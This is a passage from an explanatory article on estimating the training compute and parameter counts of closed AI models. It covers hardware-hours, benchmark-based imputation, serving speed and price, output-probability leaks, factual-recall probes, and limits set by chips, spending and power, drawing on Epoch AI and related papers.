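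The number format matters more now that developers train in 8 bits as well as 16. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, a figure it scaled up from Grok-3. Together with its estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, this implies that the chips ran at 57 percent of their 16-bit peak or 29 percent of their 8-bit peak. The higher figure is outside Epoch AI's typical range. Either xAI did part of the training in 8 bits or one of the two estimates is off, and there isn't enough public information to tell which. Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as "often vague".

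Idle time is hard to account for mainly because sources define utilization differently. Meta's figure of 38 to 43 percent excludes interruptions, whereas the GPT-4 leak attributes its low utilization partly to failures and restarts. An analyst using Meta's figure therefore has to subtract idle time separately, but doing so with the leaked figure would count it twice.

GPT-4.5 shows what happens when the analyst has to guess nearly everything. To estimate what OpenAI spent on the run, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s and between 90 and 165 days. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI sees an 80 percent chance that the true value of each lies inside its range. Adding a utilization of 30 to 50 percent and a 16-bit format gives the following extremes:

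- 40,000 chips for 90 days at 30 percent: 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 100,000 chips for 165 days at 50 percent: 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high figure is nearly eight times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 2.5. The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, though. If their errors are unrelated and the utilization range is also an 80 percent interval, the combined 80 percent interval is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶, or a factor of 1.8 on either side of the middle. Uncertainty about the number format would widen this to roughly a factor of 2. But errors in leaked inputs are often related, since a source that is wrong about the chips may also be wrong about the duration.

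### Epoch AI's precision labels

Where both methods are possible, Epoch AI's staff prefer operation counting, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. They label each estimate "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of about 30), depending on what they had to assume. An estimate is "Confident" if the developer reported every input or if utilization is the only guess, since the usual range of 30 to 50 percent is far narrower than a factor of 3. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only "Likely". Its developers said that they had trained it for a week on one V100, but not which number format they had used or whether they had used the chip's specialized circuits for matrix arithmetic. These unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four. An estimate is "Speculative" when most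 of its inputs are guesses within a credible range.

Each label covers a model's parameters, dataset size and compute, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with a well-supported compute figure can therefore have a poor label because nobody knows how much data it was trained on.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different terms. It labels the estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 "high-precision" and the one for GPT-4 "low-precision", although the documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry. Putting Grok-3 in the same class as Llama 3.1 looks generous, since Meta published the parameter count, training tokens and chip-hours for its model and xAI published none of them. The label is defensible if "high-precision" means within a factor of 3, which would put Grok-3 between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that includes all the reconstructions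 from xAI's statements.

The same list gives GPT-4.5 a "low-precision" figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. This is below the lowest hardware estimate. For that total, even with the smallest cluster and shortest run that Epoch AI considered likely, OpenAI's chips would have averaged only 21 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI preferred the hardware evidence when it estimated the cost of the run, because it knew more about the cluster and duration than about the total FLOP.

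## Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so researchers use a model's scores to estimate its compute when the figure is missing. This method, called imputation, requires no leaks about chips or parameters, but it is much less precise than counting operations.

### Reading compute off a curve

Epoch AI's procedure has four main steps:

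1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the closed model.
2. For each benchmark, plot the known models' scores against the logarithm of their compute and fit a curve.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

The curves are sigmoids, shaped like a stretched S. Very weak models do no better than chance, very strong ones approach 100 percent, and scores climb fastest in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same shape to place many benchmarks on one scale, where a model scores 50 percent if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* left out the points at the upper end of each curve and tried to predict them from the rest. It found that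 total scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two large collections of questions, were fairly predictable from compute.

Converting the score into log-odds turns the S into a straight line:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here s is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. The constants a and b come from the fit. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = (ln(s / (1 − s)) − a) / b

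Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of this kind to 809 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They found a slope b of 0.79, so a model that scores 65 percent would be expected to have used almost twice as much compute as one that scores 60 percent. Changing the wording of the questions or the number of worked examples shown to the model can shift its score by a few points, and a shift of that size can change the compute estimate considerably.

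### How scatter becomes an interval

No real model lies exactly on the curve, so an estimate read from it needs an error range. To calculate one, an analyst measures how far each known model's actual compute is from the compute the curve predicts, in powers of ten. If these differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, 90 percent of them are within 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.49 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 3. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then have a 90 percent interval of roughly 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

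The scatter can be far larger. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for each model's developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. If the logarithm of efficiency is normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude and a 90 percent interval of about a factor of 11 each way. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 186, which widens the interval to a factor of nearly 30 each way.

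Epoch AI reduces the scatter by using several benchmarks and limiting which models it uses as references. For its 2024 estimates, it kept only models that performed at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. Including less efficient models would have raised the compute estimate for every closed model. Epoch AI assumed that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were probably more efficient than Meta, so even these estimates could be too high.

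*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to the upper edge of the scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Read in reverse, the curve gives roughly the least pretraining compute with which a skilled developer could have reached a given score. It is therefore better for estimating a lower limit on a model's pretraining compute than the most likely value.

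### Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP

The most prominent use of imputation is in Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are probably below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out. As of November 2026, the newest models on the list were still from mid-2025.

| Basis for inclusion | Models, with estimates in units of 10²⁵ FLOP |
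|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (7 models) | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6; GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6; GLM-4-Plus, 3.6; GPT-4o, 3.8; GPT-4.5, 6.4 |
| Benchmark scores and other evidence (2) | Mistral Large 2, 2.1; Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 |
| Labelled speculative (10) | Claude Sonnet 4, 5.0; Claude Opus 4, 15; no figure for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 |
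| Training details, costs or company statements (14) | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8; Grok-3, 46; and 12 others |

Epoch AI also used scores to help decide which models to consider. Besides reviewing releases from developers with enough hardware, its staff searched leaderboards for models that did at least as well as the weakest of three models they already placed above 10²⁵ FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). This search could have missed a poor model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by a little-known developer.

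The speculative entries depend on longer chains of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model and that Opus 4, being larger, used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any error in the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore carries over to the newer models.

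Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had more than enough chips for a run of that size. This is weak evidence that the two models reached that scale. From OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that Sora Turbo, a later version, used 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a range centered on 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. Quality can also be an unreliable guide to compute. The image generator Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards, although its developer probably lacked the resources for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

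### Tests on models with known compute

To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the missing compute figures. In one test it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
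| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The errors in the table have a spread of about 0.36 powers of ten, which would normally mean a 90 percent interval of about a factor of four in either direction, or nearly five after allowing for the small number of tests. The estimates also depend on the choice of reference models. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the smaller Llama models in the fit and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without them.

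All the tests used open-weight models from three developers, so they can't show how well the curve fits companies that keep their methods secret. For closed models, the closest thing to a check is companies' statements about cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, the imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million. That is compatible with his statement, but a smaller, cheaper run would fit at least as well.

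Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that Anthropic said its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The two successive models had similar costs and similar compute estimates, which suggests that the imputed estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly right.

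### The estimate for GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the clearest apparent failure of imputing compute from benchmark scores. That method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the hardware estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about two to seven times as much.

Epoch AI's later writing also supports the larger numbers, although it gives costs and no new total in FLOP. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so at the same price per operation GPT-4.5 would have used somewhat less than that. A worked example in the same article assumes $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that price. Both results are at least three times the imputed figure. However, they are not independent of the hardware estimate, because Epoch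 AI used the same cluster and duration to work out the cost.

Because training methods improve, a curve fitted to older models should overestimate a newer model's compute. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is instead too low, probably because the model got unusually little from its compute. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. If so, a coding benchmark would have ranked the two models' compute in the wrong order.

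With different reference models, imputation gives a figure for GPT-4.5 that looks too high. For an OpenAI model from the same period, Mertens and colleagues' published constants reduce to

log-odds = −19.60 + 0.789 × log₁₀ C

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing, or 1.70 in log-odds. The curve then gives an imputed compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's figure. Most of the models used to fit the curve are small and open, and the adjustment for OpenAI depends on outsiders' guesses about the company's compute. Mertens and colleagues entered GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They took their figures for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, the only source they could find, and warned that these figures were very uncertain.

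### Why scores can mislead

Differences in efficiency affect every imputed figure, because the method treats a more efficiently trained model as one trained with more compute. Developers differ greatly in the performance they get from the same compute, and efficiency improves across the field over time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a late-2024 model's MMLU-Pro score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. A curve fitted to the early models would therefore have overestimated the compute of a typical late-2024 model by that factor. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably have been too high, given that Google had released it later than the other imputed models.

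Distillation also pushes the estimate up. A developer distils a model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model performs better than its own training compute would suggest. Amodei said that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using a larger or more expensive model, which removes this concern for that model. An outsider can't tell from scores alone whether a model is large or was distilled from a larger one.

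If test questions leak into the training data, a model can recall answers it could not have worked out, and imputation will overestimate its training compute. Costa's record of benchmark results includes findings of contamination, later corrections and changes of method, so a published score may not keep its original meaning. Analysts also cannot simply carry scores over to a new version of a test. For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found that differences between models were about equally large on both tests in log-odds, but about 30 percent larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points.

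As a benchmark saturates, small errors in the score cause larger errors in the compute estimate, because near the top of the S-curve a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, going from 90 to 95 percent takes almost nine times as much compute, while going from 60 to 65 percent takes less than twice as much. On a test with 200 questions, the difference between 90 and 95 percent is ten answers.

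The method does not work for reasoning models. These models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so their scores depend on the compute used to answer as well as the compute used in training. Epoch AI says it cannot impute training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro for this reason. It lists them as speculative because their developers probably built them on base models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for lack of data on the compute used to answer.

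RL also makes it harder to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten, though this figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. A curve fitted to non-reasoning models could therefore overestimate a reasoning model's compute by about the same factor. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, but Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute, so imputation would probably have given GPT-5 the higher compute estimate. Leading developers have since concentrated on reasoning models, so the method applies to few new frontier models.

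### Circular reasoning

An imputed figure can't serve as evidence that compute explains capability. Suppose an analyst imputes GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores and then plots those scores against the imputed compute. The point will land on or near the curve because the analyst used the curve to estimate the compute. With enough such points, the relationship would look much tighter than it is. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude imputed figures from studies of benchmarks and compute, and its database records how it estimated each figure so that users can identify the imputed ones.

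Studies of efficiency that use imputed compute have the same problem, because imputation assumes that the closed model gets about as much from its compute as the reference models do. An analyst who compares GPT-4o's scores with its imputed compute will find it about as efficient as those models, whatever its actual efficiency.

Excluding the imputed figures leaves little data on closed models. Of the 62 models in Costa's audit, only seven had both a compute estimate and a result on one widely used measure of capability, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Costa took many of the compute estimates from Epoch AI, so these seven are useful only if none of their estimates came from benchmark scores.

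### When a rough figure is enough

Circularity matters much less for counting the models above a threshold. A legislator asking whether a rule would cover five models or fifty doesn't need to know whether GPT-4o used 2 × 10²⁵ or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the errors in the seven imputed estimates on Epoch AI's list are unrelated and as large as those found in its tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro has about a 70 percent chance of being above 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 is almost certain to be. On average, about six of the seven would be above that threshold. Even if every imputed estimate were three times too high, only Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo would fall below it.

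Rough figures can be enough for long trends as well. In a study of growth in training compute inside and outside China, Epoch AI imputed figures for 11 prominent models that lacked them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them made no noticeable difference to the main results. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects between about 10 and 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, depending on the scenario. Putting one model on the wrong side of the threshold would hardly affect a range that wide.

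The argument is weaker for individual models near a threshold. In the tests, imputation put Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B above 10²⁵ FLOP, although both had used slightly less. The argument is also weaker when there are few models to count. According to Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing GPT-4.5's imputed figure with the hardware estimate would raise that number to three.

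## Inferring model size from prices, speed and outputs

People who use a closed model can time its answers, look up its price and test what it knows. All three are evidence about the number of parameters, because a larger model takes longer to run, costs more to serve and can store more facts. They are weaker evidence about training compute, which also depends on how much data the developer used.

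### Speed

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second, almost always sets the pace, according to imec's *What is your GPU*, an explainer from a Belgian chip research institute. That gives a simple limit for a single user's text:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active weights

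An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them reads 26.8 terabytes per second. If the active weights take up 100 gigabytes, the server can produce at most about 270 tokens per second. 100 gigabytes holds 100 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 50 billion in 16 bits.

An analyst can reverse the calculation to get an upper limit on size from an observed speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists speeds of 41.9 to 44.7 tokens per second at four providers. On eight H100s, the higher speed would allow up to 600 gigabytes of active weights. But outsiders don't know which chips the providers use for this model, or how many.

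The limit is also loose because providers serve many users at once. The server processes their requests in a batch, and each reading of the weights yields one token for every user. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens need different experts, so a large batch forces the chips to read most of the model. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* put its memory traffic for a single user at about 21 gigabytes per token with 4-bit weights, which would allow 3,047 tokens per second on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Reading all 744 billion parameters would take 372 gigabytes and reduce the maximum to about 170. An outsider who didn't know the batch size could therefore misjudge the model's size by a large factor.

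Providers can sell one model at two speeds. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a "fast mode" that costs six times as much for about 2.5 times the speed, and attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches.

Quantization and speculative decoding also make speed a less reliable guide to size. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the maximum speed without changing the number of parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which can yield several tokens for one reading of the large model's weights. *The economics of speculative decoding* explains that the benefit depends on the batch size but is not simply proportional to it. *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?* (Narahari, 2026), a post for a cloud company, cites tests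 in which the same 31-billion-parameter model ran at 870 tokens per second on one system and 3,431 on another.

Errors in speed can also grow when an analyst converts speed into model size. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the time per token rises with only the square root of model size, so an analyst who misjudges the hardware's effect on speed by a factor of two will get the size wrong by a factor of four.

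### Price

If a company doesn't sell at a loss, its price is an upper limit on what a token costs to serve. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) assumed a cost of $3 an hour for an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. At that rate, $10 pays for 12,000 seconds on one chip. Running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the chip could perform 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, or 4.7 × 10¹² per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the price would cover a model with 2.4 trillion active parameters, more than eight times the leaked figure for GPT-4.

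Chips usually achieve much lower utilization when they generate text, so the real limit is lower. The profit margin is also unknown, so price alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated model sizes from price and speed together. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 at most and cost three times as much. He modelled how quickly and cheaply H200s could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower than GPT-4o and cost $15 per million output tokens, had 400 billion parameters.

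These totals depend on the share of the model's parameters that are active, as well as on its speed. In the leaked description of GPT-4, about one parameter in six is active, so a scaled-down version with 200 billion parameters would have about 31 billion active ones. With DeepSeek-V3's proportions, a model with 31 billion active parameters would have about 560 billion in total. Large batches would make the larger model slower, but an outsider can't easily use speed and price to tell the two designs apart.

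### Output probabilities

For a time, some APIs revealed part of a model's architecture directly. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length researchers call the model's width. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but if the width is 4,096, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who recovers enough scores can therefore work out the width.

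Two papers from March 2024 exploited this: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta). Finlayson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make such measurements harder. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) reports that in 2026 providers typically returned only text, without token probabilities.

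Knowing a model's width narrows down its size but doesn't determine it. A common dense design has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, that comes to 6.4 billion. Doubling the layers would double the total, and a mixture-of-experts model of the same width could be many times larger.

### Factual recall

A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum was founded. Picking the right year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits of information, and experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that has stored more such facts should therefore have more parameters.

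Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this idea into a test with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. The easiest ask for widely known facts, while many of the hardest ask about little-cited computer scientists or the founding years of minor institutions. Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line that is roughly

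accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the size estimate by about 16 percent. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90 percent interval for a new model extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

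At a fixed model size, recall of obscure facts hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. A curve fitted to older models should therefore stay usable for longer if it estimates size from recall rather than from ordinary benchmark scores.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC also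 flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that other reasonable scoring choices put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper, which removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval accounts for how far the open models lie from the line, but not for uncertainty about how to score them. Li also had only a couple of models with a trillion or more parameters for fitting the upper end of the line.

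Refusals also cause errors. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the questions in one difficult level, compared with 15 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall accuracy was 21.5 points lower. On Li's line, that gap would make the newer model about 22 times smaller, which is hard to believe. Li treats estimates for such models as lower limits. But he excluded some open models that refuse unusually often from the calibration, so the errors for cautious closed models are probably larger than the calibration suggests.

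GPT-3.5 Turbo allows a rare outside check on Li's line because there is separate evidence that the model's width is 4,096. A dense model of that width would normally have fewer than 10 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 62.2 percent corresponds to about 250 billion on the line. Unless GPT-3.5 Turbo is an unusually sparse mixture of experts, or OpenAI changed the model between the two tests, the line overestimates its size by more than a factor of ten.

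Nikolić is more cautious and gives only lower limits. He tested how well models could supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, which nearly every developer's training data should contain. He calibrated the method on 19 dense models. When he left each one out of the calibration in turn, he estimated its size to within a factor of two every time. For mixtures of experts, his lower limit was either half the estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the mixture clearly outperformed, whichever was higher.

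These lower limits held for all 16 open mixtures of experts that he tested, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. The halving was necessary because the method would otherwise have put WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, at 302 billion. The results for closed models include at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The largest dense model available for comparison had 405 billion parameters, which limits what the method can show about larger models.

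Both methods assume that developers trained on similar text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data, which together explained about 60 percent of the variation across 16 dense models. Averaging over many questions removes some of the remaining noise, but it can't correct for a developer that deliberately collected more reference works or academic papers than its rivals.

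For GPT-4o, estimates of the total number of parameters vary widely.

| Source | Evidence | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Speed and price | About 200 billion, within a factor of 2 |
| Li, first version | Obscure facts | 720 billion |
| Li, revised version | Obscure facts | About 390 billion, calculated from the published score; 90 percent interval 120 billion to 1.3 trillion |
| Nikolić | Famous texts | At least 111 billion |

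The other evidence is consistent with Erdil's estimate, but also with a model two or three times larger. His forecast is equally hard to check. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, whose leaked total is 1.8 trillion. Li's revised interval for GPT-5 runs from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion, so GPT-5 could be larger or smaller than GPT-4.

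### From parameters to compute

Even an exact parameter count (N) would leave training compute uncertain, because the formula 6 × N × D also depends on the number of training tokens (D). Training a model with 200 billion active parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 50 trillion.

Smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users, so a developer may train a smaller model on more tokens than would be best for training cost alone. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but training the newer model took about eight times as much compute.

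Factual recall indicates total parameters, but the formula needs active ones, so the active share must also be estimated. Among the open mixture-of-experts models in Nikolić's tests whose names give both numbers, 4 to 16 percent of the parameters are active. For GPT-5.5, Li's central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an active share of 8 percent and 22 trillion training tokens, would give about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. If 4 to 16 percent and 10 to 50 trillion tokens are also 90 percent intervals, and the errors are unrelated, the combined interval is about 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using Sturb and LawrenceC's 1.5 trillion parameters instead would lower the central figure to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

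## Limits set by a company's chips, spending and power

The number of chips a developer owns or rents sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs, whatever the model's design. Its largest run may be far below that limit, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Developers use many kinds of chips, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

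### Chip sales

The broadest limit is the number of AI chips in the world. Large chip makers such as Nvidia are listed companies that have to publish their revenue, and dividing that by the price per chip gives a rough number of chips. Since the makers often don't disclose exact sales, Epoch AI combines their financial reports with analysts' estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the database it released in January 2026 covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together, these chips equaled more than 15 million H100s in computing power and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity.

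As of May, Epoch AI estimated total AI chip sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not all of those chips were running by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before any data center has the chips. Installation then adds to the delay, though CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if the total delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

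Sales figures also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, but they use many of them to recommend content and target advertising, and Google rents others to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half. An analyst therefore needs evidence about a specific company to set a useful limit for it.

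### Power and data centers

OpenAI has provided the best evidence of this kind. It disclosed that its data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

The conversion requires assuming which chips OpenAI was using, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023, including cooling and other equipment, but about 1,100 in 2025. Applying the 2023 ratio to 1.9 gigawatts would give fewer than a million H100-equivalents, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate.

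Spending provides a rough check on the result. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion, which would pay for about 910,000 H100s running all year at $2 per H100-hour. OpenAI's stock of chips grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, an average of about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The close match depends on the assumed price, since $1.50 per hour would give 1.2 million H100s and $3 would give about 610,000.

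Leaked accounts support a bill of roughly that size. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial analysis by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, or almost $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI also had other suppliers.

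When a company doesn't disclose its power use, analysts can estimate it from its data centers. Satellite images show how many buildings and cooling units a site has, and permits can show how much electricity its generators or grid connection may supply. A site with 500 megawatts could run about 450,000 H100-equivalents at 1,100 watts each. It may have far fewer, because a finished building can stand partly empty while the owner waits for chips.

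This method works best when most of a company's chips are in a few known places. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centers in Memphis at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI knew of only a few other, smaller sites. Anthropic had about 500,000 at Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, but it also rented many chips elsewhere, so the Indiana figure is only a minimum for Anthropic's total.

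### Estimates for five laboratories

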